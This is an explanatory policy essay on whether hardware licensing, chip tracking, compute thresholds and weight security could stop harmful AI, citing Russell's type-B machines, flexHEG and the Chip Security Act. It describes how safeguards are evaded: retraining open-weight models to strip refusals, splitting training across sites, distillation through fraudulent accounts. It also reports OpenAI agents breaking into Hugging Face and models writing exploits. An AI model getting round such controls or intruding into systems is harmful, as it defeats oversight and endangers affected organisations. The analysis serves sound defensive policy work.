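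Defenders use the same technology to find and repair flaws. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. Faster repairs help, but they don't protect a hospital that fails to install them. We can't tell from this evidence whether attackers or defenders have gained more overall, because a contest can't be compared directly with a handful of investigated attacks.

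### Where harmful AI is easier or harder to stop

| | Malware | Harmful AI | Compared with malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one failure | Usually money, data or lost working time | Similar for most misuse; possibly mass deaths from a very capable system | Harder |
| Number of attackers | Many | Few can train a leading model; many can adapt or run one | Easier only for training |
| Chance to learn from attacks | Constant | Frequent for small attacks; perhaps none after the worst kind | Harder at the extreme |
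| Ability to patch | Repair the target | Repair the target, or change a hosted model; nobody can recall downloaded weights | Depends on who holds the weights |
| Size and traceability | Often tiny and easy to disguise | Gigabytes or more; exact copies are easy to identify | Easier until release |
| Hardware needed | Any computer | Advanced chips for training; much less to run a small model | Easier for the largest systems |
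| Whose machine runs it | Usually the victim's | Usually the attacker's or a hosting company's | Harder on the attacker's own machine |

Antivirus companies can tolerate missing 1 per cent of malware because most of what they miss does limited damage, and they can use each missed sample to improve the next scanner. Defenders can't rely on this kind of learning against an AI system that could kill millions of people. Smaller attacks, such as the espionage campaign that used Claude, give some warning, but only if the most dangerous systems resemble earlier, less dangerous ones.

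Repair is also slower when the target isn't a computer. A software company can sometimes publish a patch within days. The first covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast. Patching is therefore a much weaker defence against AI-designed diseases than against AI-written malware.

A model's size helps defenders until its weights are public. Some of Cohen's viruses took up less than 4,000 bytes. A model with 14 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 28 gigabytes, seven million times as much, and a company has a fair chance of noticing that much data leaving its network. Once the weights are public, size is little obstacle, because the whole model downloads in about 37 minutes over an ordinary connection of 100 megabits a second. Fingerprints also fail to identify a model after it has been retrained, just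 as signatures fail to identify malware after it has been rewritten.

An allow-list could work better for the largest AI models than it does for apps. Google has millions of apps to register, so it checks the developer's identity but not the app's contents. Few organisations train frontier models, so an inspector could spend months on each model. The failures with certificates also look more avoidable on a short list, since one authority could track every entry and ensure that every data centre received notice of a withdrawal. This advantage would be lost if the list had to include every adapted version, because sites such as Hugging Face host millions of models.

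Russell is right to be pessimistic about blocking, which has never kept up with new malware, but he is too pessimistic about approved-software schemes, which have hindered criminals even though people keep mismanaging the keys. Those schemes have worked with owners who don't want malware on their phones, so a warning and a day's delay can save an owner from a fraudster. A defence against harmful AI often won't have that advantage, because a hostile developer who owns the machine would wait a day and press "Install Anyway". An allow-list can stop him only if he cannot remove it and cannot get a suitable machine without one. Nobody could arrange that for malware, but it might be possible for the most capable AI because advanced chips are scarce.

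## Make hardware refuse uncertified AI software

Russell wants to build the allow-list into the hardware, where a computer's owner can't simply switch it off. In his 2023 Senate testimony, he contrasts type-A machines, which run anything that nobody has identified as malicious, with type-B machines, which run a program only if they have evidence that it is safe. Most computers today are type A. In his 2024 talk, he presents type-B machines as the way to stop people "who have no interest in complying with regulation".

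At first, a machine would run a program only if an authorised software producer had signed it, a test that many web browsers already apply. Later, programs would carry proofs of safety, as in Necula and Lee's system, and the machine would check those proofs. Russell prefers proofs because a machine can check them without a licensing authority, which might be slow or restrictive.

The proposal starts with chips because very few companies can make advanced ones, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. A government could require a check in every new AI chip by regulating a handful of manufacturers, whereas controlling the software directly would mean finding everyone who copies it.

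### Software that refuses unchecked machines

Russell admits that the change would be a "huge lift" for governments, industry and users. He expects it to go faster if software companies release new versions that run only on type-B machines. In his 2023 slides, *Safe AI*, hardware requires certified software and software requires certifying hardware. As more popular programs require type-B machines, people have more reason to buy them, which in turn gives software companies more reason to require them.

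But if one computer in twenty is type B, the first company to release a program that needs one gives up 95 per cent of its possible customers. It would probably do so only if a government required it or if the new machines had some benefit for the company in return.

A company could protect a model from theft by encrypting its weights so that only approved chips can decrypt them. A thief who copied the file could not run it. Encryption also makes the restriction to approved chips much harder to remove than if the program only tested what kind of machine it was on, because a hostile owner can delete such a test.

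The network effect influences only people who want the certified software. A hostile developer can keep running his own model on a type-A machine for as long as he can get one that is fast enough. He will have difficulty only when manufacturers stop making type-A machines and the old ones wear out.

Russell's plan for open-source AI also depends on the hardware. In *Written Statement*, a submission to a later Senate forum, Russell (2023) proposes that every copy of an open-source system register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. He also notes that removing the safeguards from open-source models is trivially easy. On a type-A machine, somebody could remove the shutdown code too.

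### What the chip would have to do

Suppose a hospital asks a type-B chip to run a medical model. The chip has six jobs.

1. **Hold a secret key.** The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret number, which the chip uses to sign messages. An outsider can then tell a genuine chip from software that imitates one.
2. **Start from verified firmware.** Firmware is the built-in software that starts and controls a device. The chip checks the firmware's signature before running it, and refuses old versions with known flaws. Secure Boot accepted such an old version when BlackLotus attacked it.
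3. **Identify the workload.** The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program, the weights and the settings it has received.
4. **Check a licence or a proof.** A licence is a signed message that allows this chip to run a workload with this fingerprint until a certain date.
5. **Refuse or report.** If the check fails, the chip doesn't run the workload, or it runs it and sends the regulator a signed report.
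6. **Resist opening and modification.** The owner may have the chip in his own building for years, so it needs to protect its key from somebody with tools and time.

An owner could evade the expiry date in the fourth job by setting his computer's clock back. To prevent this, the chip can generate a random number, send it to the licensing authority, and accept a renewal only if the authority's signed reply contains that number. A reply saved from last month contains a different number, so the owner can't reuse it.

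Somebody also has to choose how long a licence lasts. If licences last 30 days, a thief can use a stolen chip for up to 30 days, but a hospital can keep working through a week-long fault at the licensing authority. If they last one day, the thief can use the chip for a day at most, but a long enough outage would also disable the chips in every hospital. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 showed the risk of making so many machines depend on one supplier.

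Some of this already exists. Nvidia's H100 chips hold a key and support attestation. The sixth job is further from working, because researchers with physical access to the machine have broken current secure-hardware protections. This weakness is tolerable when a trustworthy company runs the data centre, but a hostile developer who owns the machine has physical access to it.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

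In 2025 a group of researchers published designs for a chip that could do all six jobs, under the name flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. An essay from IFP, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, summarises the designs and is by one of their authors. They add four parts to an AI chip:

- A **guarantee processor**, a second and smaller processor that encrypts and authenticates data and checks rules about how people use the main chip.
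- An **interlock**, which places the guarantee processor on the path that data take into and out of the AI chip. The check then doesn't depend on the rest of the computer being honest.
- An **anti-tamper enclosure** around both processors. If it detects interference, it wipes the secret information and disables the chip.
- A **secure update mechanism**, which lets somebody repair flaws in the guarantee processor or change its rules after the chip is in use.

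The updates make the guarantees flexible. A rule built into a chip's circuits would last as long as the chip, and nobody in 2025 could know which rules would make sense in 2030.

IFP lists rules that vary widely in difficulty. The guarantee processor could report the chip's location, or measure the computing used to train a model and stop training above a limit unless the developer had a licence. It could confirm that a model had passed an evaluation without revealing the weights to the evaluator. More ambitiously, it might confirm that a developer had given a model safety training, or had kept data about biological weapons out of it.

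A confirmed evaluation helps against a developer who lies about the results or swaps the model afterwards, but not against a backdoor the evaluation missed.

None of this was ready to manufacture when the essay appeared. The essay proposes a three-year public programme, costing about $30 million, to produce a mature prototype and demonstrate it in realistic conditions. Industry would then take over. The programme would cost little compared with a chip factory. The essay argues that companies won't do this work soon enough, if at all, because no single firm has the right mix of skills and incentives. It also calls for the whole design to be public, so that independent researchers can look for flaws and hidden backdoors.

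### Tell a harmful AI workload from other arithmetic

The scheme is weakest at the third job, identifying the workload. An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers. Weather forecasts, medical chatbots and models that write ransomware all use this operation, and nothing in the multiplication shows what the result is for.

Counting the operations helps with training. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token of data, and running the finished model takes two per weight for each token it reads or writes. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs

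6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

Very few activities need that much computation, so a chip could reasonably require a licence for it. A developer might try to avoid this requirement by splitting the job among thousands of chips, so that each does only a small share. But chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly, and the guarantee processors could count that traffic too.

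Counting operations is far less useful once a model exists. Retraining the same model on 10 million tokens could be enough to remove its refusals, and takes about 4.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, around 1.5 million times fewer than the original training. Writing a 10,000-token ransomware program takes about 1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations, the same as writing a school report of that length, so a limit low enough to catch the ransomware would also catch the report.

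A type-B machine refuses everything without approval, so it does not have to recognise harm. It only has to compare fingerprints, which is easy. But the fingerprint has to cover the model's weights as well as the software that runs it. Most researchers run their models through general software libraries that multiply whatever numbers they receive. If an authority approves the library and leaves out the weights, the chip will run any model. Cohen's compiler raised the same difficulty, since whether it did harm depended on the code somebody gave it.

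If the fingerprint does cover the weights, every adapted model needs a new approval, including the thousands that honest people make. The fingerprint still can't cover the requests that users type after approval. GTG-1002, for example, ran its espionage campaign on an unaltered commercial model, which any sensible authority would have approved.

### What a signature proves

As with ordinary programs, a valid signature proves that someone with the key approved the file, but not that the file is safe. The other checks also have limits.

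| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Someone with an authorised key approved the file, and nobody has changed it since | Whether the file is safe; whether a thief has the key |
| Licence | An authority allowed this chip to run this workload until a certain date | What people will use the workload for |
| Proof | The program meets a written specification | Any harm the specification omits |
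| Location check | The chip is near a known place | What the chip is running |

For large AI models, Russell's first stage would therefore be only as reliable as the inspection done before signing. His second stage would need proofs that nobody can yet produce for a large neural network, so a machine could more realistically require a proof about a gatekeeper such as the Airlock.

Signatures would still make it much harder to run a stolen or altered model on advanced chips. An attacker would have to deceive an inspector, steal a key, break the chip or find an older one, none of which is necessary today.

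### What exists in December 2026

Governments and companies have so far concentrated on locating chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions by routing chips through other countries.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one popular method. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which replies with its authenticated identity, and the delay shows how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

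maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip delay in milliseconds.

Say a chip is registered to a site in Kuala Lumpur, near a landmark server. If it replies to the server within 4 milliseconds, it is within 400 kilometres of it. If it has been moved to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, a reply over fibre takes at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean that the network is busy.

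The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that software-only location verification would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a working prototype on an H100 that a small team of engineers built in a few weeks from publicly available software.

The method can't locate a chip that is still in a box. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes this gap during shipping and storage, and suggests using the delay check as a first alarm, followed by a video inspection or a visit. An owner can stage a video, or fake one with AI, more easily than fool a visitor. An engineer in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another option, in which machines sold together keep checking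 that the others are still nearby, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, introduced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 to let customers monitor chips across their data centres. On 30 November 2026 it announced that some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the tool, so that the US Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool covers over 100,000 chips, and Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

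The US Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, though The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) noted that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

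The Act is much narrower than Russell's proposal. A detailed version from June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported advanced data-centre chips. A location check would qualify, but so would regular inspections or sworn inventories by a reliable company. The text doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch, a block on use outside a permitted area, or any physical change to a chip for location checks. It also doesn't direct the department to apply the rules to chips inside the United States.

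Within two years, the department would also have to study stronger ways of preventing tampering and unauthorised use, including what it would cost to defeat them on a large scale. The department could then take up to two more years to require improvements. If the Act becomes law in December 2026 with those deadlines, the first rule is due by December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030.

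Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, has come closest to asking for hardware that refuses uncertified AI software. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* (2025) reported that he wanted to stop chips from starting up without a proper licence. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that he plans a bill for 2027 requiring each advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting.

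| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it refuse uncertified software? |
|---|---|---|
| Delay-based location check | Prototype on an H100 | No, it reports where the chip is |
| Fleet Intelligence | In use on over 100,000 chips | No, it reports which chips a customer has and where |
| Chip Security Act | Cleared for the final defence bill, not yet law | No |
| Foster's operating licence | Bill planned for 2027 | No, it would stop an unlicensed chip, but a licensed chip could run any program |
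| flexHEG | Published designs and a proposed research programme | Yes, if somebody built it and set that rule |

### Who would hold the keys

Anyone who can sign programs for type-B machines can decide what those machines run. A thief with the signing key could approve malware for all of them. A government could refuse to approve software that helps its opponents, and a chip company could favour its own software over a competitor's. The flexible designs add to the danger because one signed update could change the rules on millions of chips.

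Dividing the power to approve software would help. Suppose five independent organisations each hold a key and the chip requires three signatures. A thief then has to steal three keys, and no single government can approve or block a program. But any three organisations can still approve a harmful program or block a harmless one. They therefore have to be independent in practice, and five agencies that answer to the same president would offer little protection.

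Russell proposes replacing signatures with proofs. If the chip can check a proof by itself, nobody has to ask permission to run a program, and a dissident's program would pass as easily as a bank's. This removes the authority that approves each program, but somebody still has to write the specification and sign any changes to it. A government could abuse that power too, for example by specifying that no program may send messages the government cannot read. The abuse would at least be easier to see, because the rule would be public and apply to everyone.

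### Nvidia's and China's objections

Nvidia's slogan in 2025 was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The company argues that a control built for one government is a weakness that hackers and other governments can exploit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the Chip Security Act to the Clipper chip, which the US government planned in the 1990s to put in telephones so that it could decrypt calls. Only one commercial phone included the chip, and political support collapsed over the danger of deliberately weakening security.

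The comparison fits location checks poorly, because they give nobody access to the customer's data. It fits a guarantee processor better, because that processor handles everything that enters and leaves the AI chip and can stop it working. A flaw in the processor could expose a company's weights or let an attacker shut down its data centre. Publishing the design for experts to attack, as the flexHEG researchers want to do, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

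Industry has also argued that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, replied that Nvidia had already called software-based location checks technically feasible. It added that the trade groups had set an impossible condition by wanting proof at global scale before any deployment. Foster later said that Nvidia representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), though they never put it in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Nvidia has since made its own tracking tool compulsory for some customers, so the claim that tracking is infeasible is now weak. None of this shows that chips could feasibly check every workload.

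China objects to controls that a rival country could use against it. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. China's concern is reasonable even if the H20 has none, because if chips needed approval from an American licensing authority to run, the American government could disable computers that Chinese hospitals use. This concern also gives China another reason to make its own chips, which would not include the American controls.

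IFP suggests that the same hardware could make exports easier, because a seller could allow more sales if it could verify how buyers used the chips. Foreign buyers would have more reason to accept such checks if they could inspect the design and hold some of the keys. Joint control would give the United States less leverage over buyers, which is a reason for other countries to want it and for some American officials to resist it.

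### The loss of general-purpose computing

Today a programmer can write a program and run it a few seconds later. On a machine that ran only signed software, every edit would need a new signature. This would burden students, scientists and small companies most, since they change their programs constantly and have no department to handle requests for signatures.

An exemption for programmers would solve their problem, but a hostile developer is also a programmer and could use it too. An exemption for small workloads is more promising. A personal computer could stay type A while large clusters of AI chips became type B, and most people would never notice the difference. The Chip Security Act's definitions already leave out chips that companies don't design or sell for data centres. However, anyone could still run small models without a check, and small models keep getting more capable.

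Proofs could help with some ordinary programs. Programming tools might automatically generate a simple proof, such as one that a program stays inside its own memory. A student using these tools would hardly notice the proof.

### The years needed to replace existing machines

A new rule for factories does not change the chips already in data centres. Software updates can add a location check to many of them, but not a guarantee processor or a protective enclosure. If the three-year programme in the IFP essay started in 2027, it would end in 2030. If it then took two years to design the parts into a commercial chip and five for data centres to replace their old chips, type-A chips would still be in ordinary use in 2037. These assumptions are optimistic because they leave no time for a failed prototype or a lawsuit.

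Rapid growth makes the delay look shorter than it is, because the old chips would still work even as their share of the world's AI computing power shrank. If that computing power doubled every year, chips from before the change would provide half of the total after one year, an eighth after three and about 3 per cent after five. A hostile developer needs only enough computing power for one system, which needn't be a large share of the total.

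## Cover enough chips and model weights

A hostile developer needs far more computing power to train an AI system than to run one. For training, the number of chips is

chips = operations needed ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds available).

Suppose he wants to match the training of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that it took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and labels the figure speculative. On paper an Nvidia H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, but in real training it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations is a fair assumption. If he allows 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, he needs

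(5 × 10<sup>26</sup>) ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 160,000 chips.

At roughly $30,000 each, they would cost nearly $5 billion.

To run a finished model, he mainly needs enough memory to hold the weights. A trillion weights at 4 bits (half a byte) each take up 500 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so seven can hold the model, with a little space left for the working memory each conversation uses.

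Real models need slightly more. Amazon Ergo, an open-weight model from December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights, which should take up 550 GB, but eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* gives the size of the smallest version as 626 GB. Ergo therefore needs eight H100s for the weights alone. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* gives the minimum as four of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. The older Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up about 555 GB, according to *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%*, a user's page on Hugging Face.

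Some open-weight models are larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model with 2.8 trillion weights, which by the same arithmetic needs 18 H100s. Northflank, a cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, but treats this as advice for running the model at a useful speed, not a minimum.

Training doesn't always take 160,000 chips either. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, scores slightly higher than Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, 86 times fewer than Grok 4's. The table assumes that each H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling.

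| Task | Requirement | H100 chips | Electrical power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on Grok 4's scale in 90 days | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 160,000 | 225 megawatts |
| Train on Kimi K2.5's scale in 90 days | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 1,900 | 2.6 megawatts |
| Train on Kimi K2.5's scale in a year | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 460 | 0.6 megawatts |
| Run one copy of Ergo | 626 GB of memory | 8 | 11 kilowatts |

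These figures leave out failed runs and experiments, which a developer also has to pay for. A gang that attacks thousands of companies at once would need to run more than one copy. Newer chips lower the number in every row, but training on Grok 4's scale would still take thousands of times as many chips as running Ergo.

### Chips outside any new rule

A rule that started in 2027 would leave out all the chips already in use. Epoch AI's early-2026 count of chip sales put the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of over 15 million H100s. Training on Grok 4's scale would take about 1 per cent of that, or 160,000 chips, for 90 days. Training on Kimi K2.5's scale would take about one chip in 8,000, or 1,900. The few large companies that own most of the chips would notice if 160,000 went missing, but a buyer looking for 1,900 second-hand chips would attract much less attention.

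Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled, so researchers estimate the number from court cases, news reports and resellers' claims. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a Center for a New American Security report, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The cases that prosecutors can prove are much smaller. One that the US Justice Department announced in December 2025 involved at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, or about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each.

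If the central estimate is right, smugglers moved almost enough chips in a year for a training run on Grok 4's scale, though the chips didn't all go to one buyer. The same chips could run 17,500 copies of Ergo, at eight chips per copy.

China also makes its own chips, which an American rule about chip design would not cover. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. On paper, a 910C is about four fifths as fast as an H100, so Huawei's planned output for 2026 could support about three training runs on Grok 4's scale at once.

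Small models don't need data-centre chips. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. Even Ergo fits on equipment sold in shops. In 2025 Apple began selling a desktop computer with up to 512 GB of memory, and two of them could hold Ergo's smallest version, although they would produce text much more slowly than a server. The Chip Security Act would not cover these computers.

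### Find a data centre that nobody has declared

A training site with 160,000 H100s would be hard to hide. It would use as much electricity as nearly 200,000 American homes, so it would need a large grid connection or its own power station. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. If each cooling unit can remove 1.5 megawatts of heat, the site would need about 150 units. An inspector can count them, estimate the most computing power the building could support, and compare that with what the owner has declared. Infrared images help show whether the site is running.

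Pictures of a site can't show what its computers are doing, because a bitcoin mine and an ordinary cloud data centre produce the same kind of heat. An inspector therefore also needs records from chip makers, electricity companies and customs. If a manufacturer has sold a company 200,000 chips and the company's declared sites hold 150,000, the company has to explain where the other 50,000 went. This comparison fails for smuggled chips, because the owner listed in the records is wrong.

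Satellites are little help in finding the smaller sites. A year-long training run on 460 chips uses about as much power as a large office building, and the eight chips that run Ergo use about as much as a home charger for an electric car. The developer could also rent space in a legitimate data centre, where his power use would be hidden in the total. If he rented the chips as well, the company that owned them could check his identity and watch for signs of a large training run.

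He might also split a large training run among several small sites and reduce the traffic between chips, which guarantee processors could count. *DiLoCo* (2023), from Google DeepMind, describes a way for eight groups of chips to exchange data 500 times less than usual with no loss in quality, tested on models with at most 400 million weights. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a similar method to train a model with 10 billion weights on computers on three continents. Ergo is about a hundred times larger than that model. Splitting a run makes it harder to find, but the developer still has to obtain all the chips.

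### Training thresholds lose their value

A rule that required a licence for training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have covered Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5, which came out less than seven months later and scored about the same. Kimi K2.5's training used a seventeenth of the threshold.

That comparison exaggerates the pace of progress, because Grok 4 seems to have used its computing power inefficiently. OpenAI released GPT-5 a month after Grok 4, and it scored higher. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, though this estimate is also speculative. Kimi K2.5 used one-eleventh as many operations as GPT-5 and scored slightly lower.

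*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that continued, a training run that takes 160,000 chips today would take about 20,000 in two years, or anywhere from 6,000 to 49,000 across the range. Developers also claim large recent gains. Amazon, measuring its own product, estimates that Ergo is 19.6 times as efficient on computer code as the base version of Kimi K2, according to Mint.

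A government can lower the threshold as methods improve, but a lower threshold covers more universities and small companies. At 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the rule would cover any organisation that could run 1,900 chips for three months.

Developers can lower the cost further by training their own model on a stronger model's answers to millions of questions, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies, so its claim isn't neutral, but distillation is a well-established method.

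Copying may not pass on every skill equally well. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain that model's weakness at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. This is plausible because a closed model that refuses to write exploits gives the copier few to learn from. If so, safeguards on a company's servers protect against copying as well as direct misuse.

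### How soon open-weight models catch up

Most hostile developers have no reason to train a leading model if they can download a similar one a few months later. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was about three months.

The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures how long before a given date a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap widens between releases and then narrows suddenly. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

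Government tests have found longer gaps. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

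Some of the difference may come from the tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, argues that public benchmarks make the gap look almost half its real size. But it warns that private tests may exaggerate it, because testers often use open-weight models through outside hosting companies that run them badly.

For cyberattacks, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap at 4 to 7 months in summer 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The low end comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The high end comes from long attacks against simulated company networks, where GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it used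 fewer tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar gap in October for the newer GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's measure.

Measuring the gap between models in months can hide large differences in what they can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models wrote exploits that let an attacker run any code for 20 of the flaws on average, while Kimi K3 did so for none. Yet Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, but the network had no active defenders, so the result applies best to small, badly protected companies.

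Most of these estimates of the gap fall between three and eight months, for both general ability and cyberattacks. They compare publicly available models, so defenders have more time than the figures suggest when a company keeps a model private.

### Stolen and published weights

A hostile developer who steals a leading model doesn't need the chips used to train it and doesn't have to wait for an open-weight version. Limits on large training runs are therefore much less effective if the trained models are easy to steal.

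*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights, from hacking servers to bribing employees. It defines five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand most top-priority attacks by the most capable states. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues judged that nobody could reach that level yet, and that doing so would take years and help from governments. AI companies also have to defend against criminals, but that is much more achievable.

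Sharing weights with a trusted group is also risky. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model in February 2023, and somebody posted them publicly about a week later. Companies that offer their models only through their own servers avoid this problem, because their customers never receive the weights.

If a developer releases a model's weights openly, nobody needs to steal them. AISI points out that after a release, the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards on existing copies or withdraw the model. A licence doesn't restore these controls. Shivam reports in *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* that Ergo's licence lets people modify and redistribute the model subject to an acceptable-use policy. Somebody planning a crime is unlikely to obey that policy.

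The safeguards that remain in a downloaded model's weights are weak, because anyone can cheaply retrain the model to stop refusing. Often retraining isn't even necessary. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's requests but complied after AISI repeated them a few times, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive retraining. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) simulated retraining attacks while training a model, and adjusted its weights so that those attacks failed. Qi, Wei and colleagues tested this method and another later that year in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the attack, such as shuffling the training examples differently, could defeat the protection, which matters because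 a hostile developer can try as many variations as they like.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the original training has worked better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered texts related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models still lacked the knowledge after retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text on the subject. But that retraining takes only about nine hours on one H100, so the result doesn't show that the protection would survive a determined attack. The models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

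Filtering is better suited to biology than to hacking. A medical chatbot doesn't need most details of how to make a virus more dangerous, but a model that writes secure software needs information about how software fails.

### What open release offers in return

Open-weight models have large benefits, and some of these benefits come from the same features that make the models risky. AISI lists privacy as one benefit, since a hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. Users can adapt the model to their work, and no provider can change or withdraw it. Researchers need weights for some safety work, including inspections that compare a suspect model with a clean one.

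Defenders use open-weight models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, which assesses AI risks, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

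Papadatos has the better argument about speed. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. A defender with the same model still had to wait for the update or find another way to block the attack. But this argument concerns particular abilities, and it gives little reason to withhold an open-weight model that is no better at hacking than those already available.

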